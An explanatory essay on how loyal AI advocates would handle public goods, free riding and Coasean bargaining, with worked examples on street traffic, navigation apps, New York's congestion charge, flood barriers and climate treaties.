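# Public goods and free riding when everyone has a loyal AI agent

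## Public goods, free riding and what a loyal agent does

A public good benefits even people who did not pay for it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. Street lighting, clean air and national defence are standard examples. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Economists have long argued that free riding leaves societies with fewer public goods than their members would choose.

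If every person and organisation had an AI agent that could negotiate, pay and sign on their behalf, many deals that now fail for lack of time or information would go through. But the same agents might not pay for public goods such as a stable climate or an open web, because each might serve its user best by letting others pay.

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. A loyal advocate is an AI agent that pursues its principal's interests, as the principal sees them, and no one else's. Real agents make mistakes, and their developers have interests of their own. We ignore both problems here so that any remaining shortfall in public goods cannot be due to disloyal or incompetent agents.

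### Public goods and their neighbours

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others, and by whether a supplier can keep out people who do not pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson introduced the first test into modern economics in 1954 and Richard Musgrave added the second in 1959. Bread is a private good on both counts. A film in a cinema is a club good because the owner can turn people away, but one viewer does not use up the film. Fish in the open sea are a common resource, since nobody can easily keep boats out and every catch leaves fewer fish. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* divides common resources further, into those open to anyone and those that a community shares but can close to outsiders.

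A good can change category as technology, congestion or access changes. Anyone with a receiver could pick up an analogue radio broadcast, whereas a digital broadcaster can restrict its signal to subscribers. An untolled road is close to a public good at night and a common resource at rush hour, and a toll gate brings it nearer to a club good. Free riding can also arise with common resources, where contributing means holding back, such as by fishing, driving or emitting less.

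### A thousand people with £1 each

Suppose a thousand people have £1 each, which they can keep or give to a common fund. Every £1 given provides 1p of benefit to each person, whether or not they gave, so it creates £10 of benefit in total. Each person ends up with £10 if everybody gives and £1 if nobody does. But each giver gets back only 1p from their own £1.

| Number of others who give | You end with, if you give | You end with, if you keep your £1 |
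|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0.01 | £1.00 |
| 500 | £5.01 | £6.00 |
| 999 | £10.00 | £10.99 |

Keeping the pound is better by 99p in every row. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all do worse when nobody cooperates than when everyone does. Laboratory experiments use the same structure. A person who starts with z and gives b ends up with z − b plus α times the sum of all gifts, where α is the return to each member from one unit given. With N members, the dilemma exists whenever α is between 1/N and 1. Here α is 0.01 and 1/N is 0.001.

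If each of the thousand people has a loyal advocate, better information does not help, because the right-hand column is the better choice in every row, whatever the others do. A faster advocate reaches the same answer sooner. A more faithful one may make matters worse, since some people give out of habit, embarrassment or a mistake about their own interests, and a careful agent would correct the mistake. There is some evidence that calculation reduces giving. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models built to reason at length before they answer became free riders in public goods games, although the contributions of some other models rose to a high level and stayed there.

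Good agents help fund public goods when paying already serves the principal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a trade union that offers members an insurance discount. Joining may then be worth the fee, but some people stay out because they never open the letter about the offer, which an agent would open for them.

### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on loyal advocates has four premises. Each advocate does whatever leaves its own principal best off. People who do not pay receive the good anyway. There are so many participants that one contribution costs more than it returns to the principal who makes it, and changes nobody else's choice. And no outside authority can make anyone pay or keep a promise. If the principals care only about their own benefit, no advocate contributes, so there is no good to free ride on, and each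 principal ends with £1 when £10 was possible.

Every remedy works by making one of these premises false.

| Premise | Remedies that attack it |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Cooperative behaviour that developers build in; agents that ask what would happen if everyone chose alike |
| Non-excludability | Tolls, paywalls and memberships; tying the good to something people already buy |
| Many parties | Bargaining in small groups; assurance contracts; promises conditional on what others promise |
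| No outside enforcement | Taxes, fines and binding law |

Payment for public goods has long been tied to services that people can't get without paying. British lighthouses, for example, were often funded by dues that shipowners had to pay at port for their ships to dock. Penalties are the most familiar remedy for free riding, but monitoring and punishment use up resources, so the good costs society more than it would if people contributed willingly.

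Some remedies change two premises at once. A conditional promise makes one person's choice affect the choices of others, but only if somebody can enforce it. Under voluntary participation, anyone may stay out of an agreement and pay nothing, so a court may enforce a promise that a person chose to make but may not force payment from someone who made no promise. This difference matters because an advocate can work out that its principal might gain by never signing.

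### Thresholds and two-party deals

Some shared projects have a different structure from the thousand-person example. In a version with one rule changed, the fund produces nothing until 600 people have given, and then produces £10 of benefit for each of the thousand. If exactly 599 others have given, the next person is pivotal, meaning that their choice decides whether the good is provided. Paying £1 brings that person £10, so a loyal advocate pays at once.

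It is hard to know when one's gift is pivotal. A £1 gift that would bring £10 if pivotal is worth making only if the chance of that is above one in ten. Suppose each of the other 999 people gives with a probability of 60%, independently of the rest. The chance that exactly 599 of them give, which would make one more gift pivotal, is about 2.6%. The expected return on the pound is then 26p, so the advocate keeps the pound. Two outcomes are stable: either exactly 600 people give or nobody does. An assurance contract, a pledge to pay that binds only if enough others also pledge, tries to steer people towards the better one. The original example has no such outcome to steer towards, because one more gift never pays for itself, however many others give.

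Agreement is easier still between two parties. David Hume described two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they own in common. Each can see that if he fails to do his part, the other will stop and the project will fail. Hume thought such an agreement was impossible among a thousand people, because each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Suppose that a radio station costs £150 and is worth £100 to Bob and £100 to Sally. Neither will buy it alone, so neither can credibly hope that the other will go ahead without them. If they can agree to pay £75 each, both gain £25. An earlier encyclopedia entry by Russell Hardin also attributes the difference to the parties' ability to coordinate on acting together.

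Refusing to contribute is a weak threat in a large group. If 999 people withdraw from the fund to punish one free rider, each of them loses almost £9. Bargaining between AI advocates, for instance over traffic on a street, is therefore most promising where only a few parties matter and each can block the deal.

### How much should a group provide, and does size matter?

Samuelson also stated when a group has enough of a public good. For an ordinary good, each buyer compares the price with what one more unit is worth to him or her. Everyone enjoys the same unit of a public good, so the values have to be added up across people. The efficient amount is the one at which

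v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = c,

where each v is what one person would pay for a little more of the good and c is what a little more costs. In the thousand-person example the values always sum to £10 and the cost is always £1, so the group should give everything it has. If the benefit shrank as the fund grew, giving should continue until a further pound brought each person only 0.1p, since a thousand times 0.1p is £1. Somebody who counts only their own benefit stops as soon as the next pound returns them less than £1.

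Samuelson, in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, wrote of the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to reach the efficient amount of a public good. As Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson held that the solution exists and could be found with enough knowledge, but that individuals can hide what the good is worth to them in the hope that others will pay. Giving their loyal agents unlimited computing power would not change that incentive.

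The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (Prajapati, 2025) shows what is right in this claim with a model of roommates who each divide ten hours a week between reading and cleaning a shared room. If n roommates act separately, each cleans for 10/(2n + 1) hours, but the efficient amount is 3⅓ hours each at any group size. Each roommate would clean for two hours in a group of two and eighteen seconds in a group of a thousand.

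Total cleaning still rises slightly with group size. Two roommates produce four hours between them, three produce almost 4.3, and a thousand produce just under five, while the shortfall grows from under three hours to more than 3,300. On these assumptions, Olson was right that bigger groups fall further short, but they do not necessarily achieve less. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, point out that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute them. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, prove a stronger result for competing groups such as lobbies. If the burden of extra effort rises steeply enough for each member, the larger group is more likely to win, even when its members must divide the prize.

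Group size should also be distinguished from each member's return on a gift. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found in experiments that larger groups did worse when each member's return shrank as the group grew. In the thousand-person example, the return is fixed at 1p, so adding members doesn't change the advocate's calculation but increases what the group loses if people don't give. A gift breaks even for a group of a hundred and returns ten times its value to a group of a thousand.

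### What if principals care about other people?

One objection is that this argument overstates how selfish most people are. A loyal advocate serves its principal's interests as the principal sees them, so it must give something if the principal wants others to do well.

The example shows how much concern is enough. Let w be the value the principal puts on £1 of benefit to another person, as a fraction of £1 of benefit to themselves. Giving £1 returns 1p to the principal and 1p to each of 999 others, so it pays when

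0.01 + 9.99w > 1,

which means when w is above 0.099. A principal who values a stranger's pound at 10p should want the advocate to give. This is not saintly. The figure is low because the fund is so productive, and in a large group it is roughly one divided by the total return. If each pound created £2 of benefit in place of £10, the principal would have to value a stranger's pound at about 50p.

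Caring about a few close people does much less to make someone contribute. Someone who cares about four relatives exactly as much as about themselves counts 5p of benefit from each pound contributed, so they keep the pound. They would contribute only if they cared that much about more than 99 other people.

Olson doubted that altruism would matter in large groups, because nobody would notice the effect of one gift. He wrote that a man who tried to hold back a flood with a pail would seem "more of a crank than a saint". That reasoning is mistaken in this example, because a thousand pennies add up to £10 even if no recipient notices a penny. A good agent can count the total and has no reason to ignore it, so here it makes a caring principal more effective.

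Experiments with people partly support the objection. *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) linked four German laboratories so that students could play in groups of 60 and 100. In each of ten rounds, every student had €1.20 to keep or give, and each euro given returned only 2 or 4 cents to each member. The large groups contributed much as small ones do, although Olson's theory predicts almost no giving. At the same return, groups of 100 gave more than groups of 60, and cutting the return from 4 cents to 2 reduced giving sharply. Concern for others would explain both patterns, since a gift does more good when it reaches more people or returns more to each. Weimann and colleagues favour another explanation, that people give when the advantage of mutual cooperation is easy to see. If they are right, an advocate might raise contributions just by showing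 its principal the table above.

Ordinary altruism still leaves a large gap. Suppose 300 of the thousand principals care enough to give. Everyone then receives £3 of benefit, and the 700 who kept their pound have £4, but everyone would have had £10 if all had given. If each extra pound adds less benefit than the last, principals who care may also leave the giving to one another, because someone who wants the good to exist has less reason to give once others have.

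Contributions also tend to fall over time. In the small comparison groups that Weimann and colleagues ran, each with eight members spread across the four laboratories, average contributions fell from 41.8% of the available money in the first round to 12.6% by the end. A common explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, willing to pay their share as long as others do. A loyal advocate for such a person would give at first and stop when it saw others keep their money, probably sooner than the person would.

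## AI advocates bargaining over street traffic

A driver who cuts through a residential street gets a shorter trip but imposes fumes, noise and delay on other people. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Governments usually respond with bans, speed limits or taxes. If everyone had a loyal AI advocate, drivers and residents might strike a deal instead. Roads are a useful test of this idea because researchers have measured what happens when many drivers follow advice that is good for each of them individually, and when a city charges them for access.

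### The Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining cost little. In its usual form, the Coase theorem holds that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. "Efficient" here means that no further deal could make everyone involved better off.

Suppose a delivery firm saves £5 a day by sending a truck down a street of 40 households, and the fumes do 20p of harm to each household, or £8 in total. If the residents have a right to clean air, the firm would have to offer them at least £8, which is more than the £5 it saves, so it takes the longer route. If the firm has a right to use the street, the residents can pay it £6 to stay away, which leaves the firm £1 better off and the residents £2 better off. The truck stays away in both cases, but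 the residents pay only in the second. If the short cut saved the firm £10, the truck would use the street in both cases, but the residents would get compensation only if they held the right.

Bargaining has what economists call transaction costs, though. Somebody has to find the 40 households, agree on terms with them and check which way the truck went. Keeping the truck away is worth £3 a day in total, so nobody will make a deal that costs more than that to arrange. Without a deal, the truck's route depends entirely on who held the right to begin with.

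### Krier's proposal

Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make such deals easy enough to be routine. Krier leads the frontier policy development team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has a personal advocate, which learns its principal's preferences in detail and bargains with millions of other agents. It might learn, for instance, that its principal will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday.

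Under this scheme, the advocate of a parent whose child has asthma would broadcast a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent would compare this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route, then pay or go around. If a neighbour in labour needed the fastest route to hospital, the other advocates would drop their price to zero or even pay to clear the road. An escrow service, which holds the money until both sides have done their part, would replace most lawsuits.

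Krier contrasts his scheme with the road closures in his former London neighbourhood, which kept cars out at certain times and annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. Under his scheme, a taxi could pay a "cut-through" fee that varied with demand. An £8 fee would stop a truck that saves £5 by cutting through but not one that saves £10, whereas a ban stops both.

Krier also expects agents to help people who are too scattered to organise. If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for their consent. This is most convincing when the residents have the right to refuse, because the factory then has to seek their agreement. If the factory has the right to emit, the residents have to raise the money to stop it. On the street of 40 households, 25 could pay 20p each to keep the truck away, and the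 other 15 would breathe the same air without paying. Each loyal agent would try to get its own household into the group that doesn't pay. Krier proposes a bargaining club whose rules reward honest figures, but a voluntary club cannot collect from households that decline to join.

The proposal has attracted public money. Obadia (2026) set out a research programme for ARIA, a British public funder, on agents that act as "faithful representatives" and make it easier to find partners and to negotiate and enforce agreements.

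### The limits that Krier accepts

Bargaining cannot begin until somebody decides whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier calls this a constitutional choice, because it determines who ends up richer. The choice can also change what happens on the street, contrary to the simple theorem. A household with little money might be able to offer only £5 for quiet but refuse £50 to give up a right to quiet it already had. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a factory because he needs cash. Krier would start from existing legal rights and leave changes to democratic politics, which he hopes agents will improve.

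Krier also accepts that agents need a state to enforce their agreements. If a delivery company agrees to the clean air fee and then refuses to pay, a court must be able to force it to. The state can break its own promises too, and no higher court can force it to keep them. Krier takes this point from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and replies that public prices and automated auditing would at least make bad faith easier to see and bring worse consequences for it.

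Krier leaves catastrophic risks to state prohibition rather than bargaining. Someone who wants to release a pathogen is not looking for a deal, and no fee could compensate for a threat to civilisation. His position is less hostile to government than his opening pages suggest, since the state would assign rights, enforce contracts and forbid the worst acts, leaving advocates to bargain over the rest.

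### When everyone has an advocate

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, are more cautious. They agree that agents can do most of the work of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating terms and monitoring compliance, at low cost. But they argue that even if each person is right to use an agent, people can end up worse off when everyone uses one.

Shahidi and colleagues use the job market as an example. AI has made it very easy to send a tailored application, and many firms report several times as many applications as in earlier years. Each extra application helps the person who sends it, but the employer has to read it and finds it harder to pick out the right candidate. They expect platforms to respond by restoring barriers to such actions, for instance by charging users for each post. In the abstract of the final version, they call the net effect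 of agents on welfare "an empirical question".

Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* uses a simulated marketplace to show how large the problem could become. In the simulation, customers look for contractors. Each customer has hidden preferences over six attributes of a contractor, and a match forms if it is good enough for both sides. At small scale, AI improved the matches, mainly because language models could extract more information from customers' written descriptions of what they wanted.

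The experimenters then gave more and more customers an agent that could send requests to providers. Once every customer had one, providers received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Customers also received fewer replies in total, about ten for every 48 they had received before.

Prices recovered most of the loss. When providers and customers can see a price, they no longer have to contact one another to find out who wants what most. A thousand participants form 499,500 possible pairs, but if each deals with a common exchange, the market needs only about a thousand messages. The 88% depends on how much attention the designers gave each provider and how much each message used up, so it is not a forecast. The mechanism still matters for Krier's proposal, because if every truck had to haggle with every household on every possible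 route, there would be too many negotiations to handle even before the streets became congested. His truck avoids this by reading a posted price, but someone then has to combine the prices of 40 households into one and have the authority to make the truck pay it.

### Two roads

An example from the economist Arthur Pigou shows what loyal route planners do when nobody has that authority. Two roads connect a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes when half of them use it.

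| Share of drivers on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Minutes on the wide road | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 60 | 48.75 |
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 75% | 45 | 60 | 48.75 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The narrow road is never slower than the other road, so each loyal planner recommends it. Every trip then takes 60 minutes, although splitting drivers evenly between the two roads would cut the average to 45. If x is the share of drivers on the narrow road, the average time in minutes is 60(1 − x) + 60x², which is lowest when x is one half.

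With two drivers, bargaining solves the problem easily. If both take the narrow road, each needs 60 minutes. If one moves to the wide road, that driver still needs 60 minutes but the other needs only 30. The driver who stays can pay the other a small sum to move, and both gain.

A similar deal exists for a thousand drivers. The 500 on the narrow road could each pay 15 minutes' worth of money to someone on the wide road, leaving everyone with the equivalent of a 45-minute trip. But a driver who declined the deal could take the narrow road in about 30 minutes and pay nothing. A loyal advocate would notice this, and the other 999 drivers cannot prevent it unless somebody controls the entrance to the road.

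A toll does limit entry to the narrow road. At an even split, one more driver there delays each of the other 500 by 0.06 minutes, or 30 minutes in total. If an hour is worth £20, a toll equal to the value of that delay would be £10. A driver on the narrow road would then spend 30 minutes and £10, which together are equivalent to the 60 minutes spent on the wide road. If more than half the drivers chose the narrow road, the combined time and toll would exceed that, and some would move back. The planners remain perfectly loyal, and the toll changes only the prices they work with.

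The toll alone leaves drivers no better off, however, because each still gives up the equivalent of 60 minutes in time and money combined. The whole gain is the toll revenue, worth 15 minutes per driver, and drivers benefit only if they get it back in cash or in services such as better buses.

It therefore matters who has the right to charge. A private owner maximizing revenue from the narrow road would also set the toll at 30 minutes' worth, because a toll of 20 or 40 minutes' worth would bring in about 13 minutes' worth per driver instead of 15. Traffic would be the same under a private owner as under a city government, as the Coase theorem predicts, but the owner could keep all the gain. This result depends on a wide road that never slows down and on drivers who all value time equally. If the wide road could also fill up, the owner of the narrow one could profit by charging too much.

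### What navigation apps have done to traffic

A navigation app that recommends the fastest route is already a simple loyal advocate. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Cabannes, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps saved its users 6.5% of their travel time on average. Users it sent off their usual route saved 12.5%. The estimates come from Google itself and cover the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier than usual. Cabannes and colleagues expected larger savings as traffic returned.

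Other models give reason to doubt that. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) ran simulations that combined drivers' GPS records with routes from four commercial services and varied the share of drivers who followed those routes. The services reduced carbon dioxide emissions in light traffic, but in heavy traffic they did so only while few drivers used them, and the benefit shrank, disappeared or reversed as more did. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) proved for a simpler network that some of the traffic can pile up at the start instead of getting through, and linked this to the share of drivers who follow an app. According to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), early research on driver information similarly found that well-informed drivers gained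 a lot while they were few, but that their advantage could disappear as others caught up.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one simulation study in which routing for the common benefit, close to the social optimum, cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%, or one to three minutes per traveller.

Google has also tried a mild version on real roads. In a six-month trial in ten large American cities, Google Maps steered drivers away from selected congested stretches and towards alternatives that took about as long. The company turned this rerouting on every other day across each whole city, so that it could compare similar days with and without it. Google Research reports that traffic improved.

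The two-road example suggests why such a small intervention can work. If just 100 of the thousand drivers move to the wide road, the average falls from 60 minutes to 54.6, which is more than a third of the possible saving. The 100 drivers still take 60 minutes, so nobody is worse off. But each of them could now save six minutes by returning to the narrow road, and a loyal planner would tell them so. In the trial, Google chose the routes and asked drivers to give up very little. Larger sacrifices are harder to obtain because drivers remain free to ignore the advice, as *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* (2024) points out.

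### New York's congestion charge

New York has charged most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times since January 2025. Taxis and ride-hailing cars pay a smaller fee per trip. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to compare speeds in the toll zone with those in a weighted combination of other large American cities. They estimate that the toll made traffic there 11% faster. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, probably because some drivers came back when they learned the roads were faster.

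Simpler measures conflict. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll, reports 15% less traffic (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*). SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) puts weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 at 3.4% below the same period of 2025, so drivers are not returning. Yet the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records, while the state's figures show vehicle speeds in the zone up 4% in 2025. None of these figures measures what would have happened without the toll. Cook and colleagues try to estimate that, so their result deserves more weight, provided the other cities are a fair guide to New York.

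The evidence on air quality is weaker. Spangler (2026), in *congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality*, reports that Cook and colleagues found no detectable change in fine particles, and that a city report found almost no statistically significant change in pollution after a year. But Harvey (2025), in *Congestion pricing is working in New York City*, describes a study that found cleaner air across the region. The toll charges cars for entering the zone regardless of how much they pollute, so a fee on diesel fumes like the one Krier describes might do more to protect residents' lungs.

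Many of the people who gained from the toll never paid it. Cook and colleagues found that speeds rose by 6.4% on roads where at least 80% of drivers were heading to or from the zone, and rose slightly even on roads with few such drivers. An earlier version of the paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), put the gain to drivers at $14.3 million a week or more before counting any use of the revenue, and most of it went to people on untolled trips outside the zone. Ambulance patients benefited too. *Congestion Pricing and Emergency Medical Service Response* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the toll cut ambulances' total travel times by 63 to 70 seconds.

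Settling who could impose the charge took about seventy years. As Cook and colleagues recount, the economist William Vickrey proposed pricing for Manhattan in the 1950s, Congress blocked one plan in 1977, and another failed in the state Assembly in 2008. The state authorised the current scheme in 2019. Governor Kathy Hochul paused it weeks before its planned start in 2024, then revived it at $9 instead of the $15 the MTA's board had approved.

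The federal government under President Trump then tried to withdraw its approval, as one might expect from Krier's point about sovereigns. Judge Lewis Liman ruled on 3 March 2026 that the government had no authority to do so (Washington Examiner, *Judge rules NYC congestion pricing legal in battle with federal government*, 2026). "The democratic process worked," he wrote, as quoted by CBS News. In July an appeals court turned down two suburban counties that wanted to pause the toll, which had raised $500 million the year before (Uebelacker, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*, 2026). The federal government was still appealing Liman's ruling in November (Colon, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*, 2026). A week later it offered other cities $100 million for traffic schemes that could include congestion charges.

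Loyal advocates could have sped up parts of this by showing drivers how much time they stood to save, or by working out what compensation the suburbs would accept. But they could not have created the right to charge, which had to come from a legislature and survive in court.

### Few parties or a gate

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model of firms that replace workers with AI to show how quickly bargaining gets harder as the number of parties grows. Each firm saves on wages but reduces the spending that all the firms depend on, and with N equal firms it bears only 1/N of that loss. As long as firms automate some but not all of their tasks, the amount they automate beyond what would be best for them jointly is proportional to 1 − 1/N. This excess is zero for a monopolist, half its maximum with two firms and 90% with ten.

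The paper concludes that only a tax can remove the excess, and that Coasean bargaining cannot, because each firm would gain by breaking any voluntary agreement. That argument is too strong if courts are available, since a contract with penalties could bind the firms that signed it. But a firm that never signed would still profit from the others' restraint.

The number of people involved matters less if someone can exclude those who do not pay. A road with a toll gate can serve a million drivers without negotiation, because each driver's advocate only has to compare the price with the time saved. Agents would make tolls cheaper to collect and easier to adjust by hour, street or type of vehicle.

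Krier hopes that the same methods will eventually help to fund national public goods. But in his street examples, someone needs access to a particular place and can be charged for it, whereas nobody needs permission to benefit from a stable climate. Even in New York, where drivers pay to enter part of the city, most of the gain to drivers went to people who never entered that part, and their advocates would have had no reason to offer any money.

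## Climate treaties and the choice not to join

Climate talks involve about 200 governments with professional negotiators, far fewer parties than the drivers in a large city. Loyal AI advocates should be able to help where deals fail because bargaining is slow and clumsy. But a country can also stay out of a treaty and still benefit when the members cut their emissions.

In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) argue that earlier accounts of the Coase theorem overlooked what it means for a bargain to be voluntary. In the first stage of their two-stage model, each party decides on its own whether to take part. In the second, those who take part bargain perfectly among themselves, and those who stay out pay nothing.

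### Ten towns and a flood barrier

Suppose ten towns on an estuary want a flood barrier that costs £30 million and is worth £10 million to each of them. The barrier would protect all ten, whoever paid. The towns that join the project split the cost equally. Three towns would only break even, so assume the barrier is built only if at least four join.

| Other towns that join | Your gain if you join | Your gain if you stay out |
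|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | £2.5 million | 0 |
| 4 | £4 million | £10 million |
| 6 | £5.7 million | £10 million |
| 9 | £7 million | £10 million |

Joining is better only when exactly three others join, because the town's decision then determines whether the barrier is built. If four or more others join, the town gets the barrier anyway and saves its share of the cost by staying out.

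The towns are identical, so suppose that each joins with the same probability. In equilibrium, joining and staying out must be equally good on average, or every town would switch to the better option. If P(k) is the chance that exactly k of the other nine join, this means that

2.5 × P(3) = 6 × P(4) + 5 × P(5) + … + 3 × P(9).

The left side is what a town gains by joining when it is pivotal. The right side is what it pays unnecessarily when enough others have already joined. The two sides are equal when each town joins with a probability of about 0.19. Fewer than two towns then join on average, and the barrier, worth £100 million to the ten towns combined, gets built only 9.7% of the time. Bargaining never fails in this example, so the barrier goes unbuilt only when too few towns join.

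Town councils don't make such decisions at random, but Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, defend the mixed-strategy equilibrium because it also describes parties with small differences that the others cannot see. They also argue that it captures the real uncertainty about whether countries will agree on a meaningful treaty.

### Choosing the four who pay

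The model also has much better equilibria, in which exactly four towns join. None of the four wants to leave, because the project would collapse and the town would lose its £2.5 million gain. None of the other six wants to join, because it would pay £6 million for a barrier that would be built anyway. This outcome is efficient because the barrier always gets built, but each of the six outsiders gains four times as much as each town that pays.

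The difficulty is deciding which four of the ten towns should join. AI advocates could agree to hold a public lottery, which would give each town a 40% chance of gaining £2.5 million and a 60% chance of gaining £10 million. Each town would gain £7 million on average, as much as if all ten had shared the cost. A town that was drawn would do best to join if it believed the other three would otherwise give up. But if it refused, the others would want to draw a replacement, and a town that expects a second draw has good reason to refuse.

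Dixit and Olson also find that the efficient equilibrium does not survive even very small transaction costs. How small depends on the size of the group. In the example, a town that knows it is one of the four would still attend if attending cost £1 million. But if a good is worth v to each member and needs at least m members to be worthwhile, each of the m gains at most v/m, because m − 1 members could not have made a profit. If the good needs 400 members and is worth £10 to each, nobody gains more than 2.5p by joining, which is less than the value of the time it takes to read the agreement.

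The equilibrium in which all ten towns behave alike is even more fragile. If attending costs each town just £100,000, or 1% of what the barrier is worth to it, attending is no longer worth the cost at any probability of joining, so the only outcome left in which all towns behave alike is that none attends. Agents that read, travel and negotiate at almost no cost would help here, but they would only restore the one-in-ten chance unless they could also settle who pays.

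Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested the model on people in a laboratory. The groups fell short of full efficiency, as Dixit and Olson predicted, but voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than the theory implies, particularly in larger groups. This is encouraging for human negotiators but less so for loyal advocates, whose calculations might bring them closer to the theoretical result. Letting the participants talk beforehand did little to help them form an efficient group, so a lottery would probably need firmer backing than an exchange of messages.

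### Why treaties end up small or shallow

In the flood example, four members are enough to achieve the whole benefit. Climate change is harder because each additional country that cuts its emissions adds to the benefit, so a treaty with four members fails to achieve most of the possible benefit.

Barrett (1994) studied treaties that have to be self-enforcing because no third party can enforce them, and found that they can achieve little when many countries share the resource. Hong and Karp set out a simple version of Barrett's model. Suppose there are 200 identical countries, and one country's emissions cut gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1 but costs the country making it 3.5. No country would make the cut alone, yet each cut creates a total benefit of 200. Treaty members do what is best for them jointly, so they make the cuts once there are at least four of them.

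If all 200 countries joined, any one of them could leave and save 2.5 (the cost of 3.5 less its own benefit of 1). The others could threaten to stop too, but as in the thousand-person fund, nobody would believe them, because each of them would lose 195.5 by stopping. The threat becomes credible only in a treaty of exactly four, where the three remaining members would be better off stopping if one left. Four countries therefore join and 196 stay out.

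| Cost of one country's cut | Countries that join | Possible gain for the world | Gain achieved | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 39,300 | 786 | 2% |
| 49.5 | 50 | 30,100 | 7,525 | 25% |
| 149.5 | 150 | 10,100 | 7,575 | 75% |
| 189.5 | 190 | 2,100 | 1,995 | 95% |

The last row is the only one in which almost every country joins, and it is also the one with the least to gain. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves that the same pattern holds for a broader class of games. A treaty can sustain full cooperation among all countries only when the total gains are small.

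Negotiators can also attract members by asking less of them, since a country then saves less by staying out. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) found in the laboratory that few players joined a coalition whose rules required full cooperation. A treaty with many signatories may therefore change little.

Some models give more hopeful results. Karp and Simon (2012) show that the result depends on the examples earlier economists chose, and identify conditions under which large coalitions form even when the gains are large. Hong and Karp found that when each country joins with some probability, as in the flood example, participation becomes high if cutting emissions costs a country only slightly more than the benefit it gets from its own cut. If the cost falls below that benefit, each country will cut emissions without a treaty. AI systems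 that made clean energy cheaper might therefore do more for the climate than ones that negotiated well.

### Kyoto, Paris and Montreal

Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and requires a lot of its members. Some delegates wanted to use it as a model for the climate talks in Kyoto ten years later. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade between members and non-members, whereas the Kyoto Protocol has nothing to deter free riders, a difference that Barrett identified as crucial.

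The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for richer countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. The 2015 Paris Agreement sought broad participation, and almost every country joined, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left for the second time in January 2026, a year after giving notice, and the agreement gave the remaining members no way to penalize the withdrawal.

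This fits Barrett's theory, but three treaties are too few to prove it. The Montreal Protocol had other advantages, including affordable substitutes for many of the chemicals and a fund that helped poorer countries pay for them. It is also hard to know what countries would have pledged without the Paris Agreement.

### Clubs and border charges

The flood example shows how a trade penalty could change the decision to join. Suppose the group that builds the barrier can then exclude outsiders from trade worth £4 million to each of them. If four towns have joined, a fifth would have to pay £6 million to avoid a £4 million penalty, so it stays out. If seven have joined, the eighth town's share is only £3.75 million, so it joins, and the last two follow. The group settles at either four members or all ten. A penalty above £6 million would bring in everyone as soon as four had joined.

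In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would commit to a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, a fairly small tariff created a large and stable club, as long as the carbon price was moderate. No stable coalition achieved much without a penalty for non-members.

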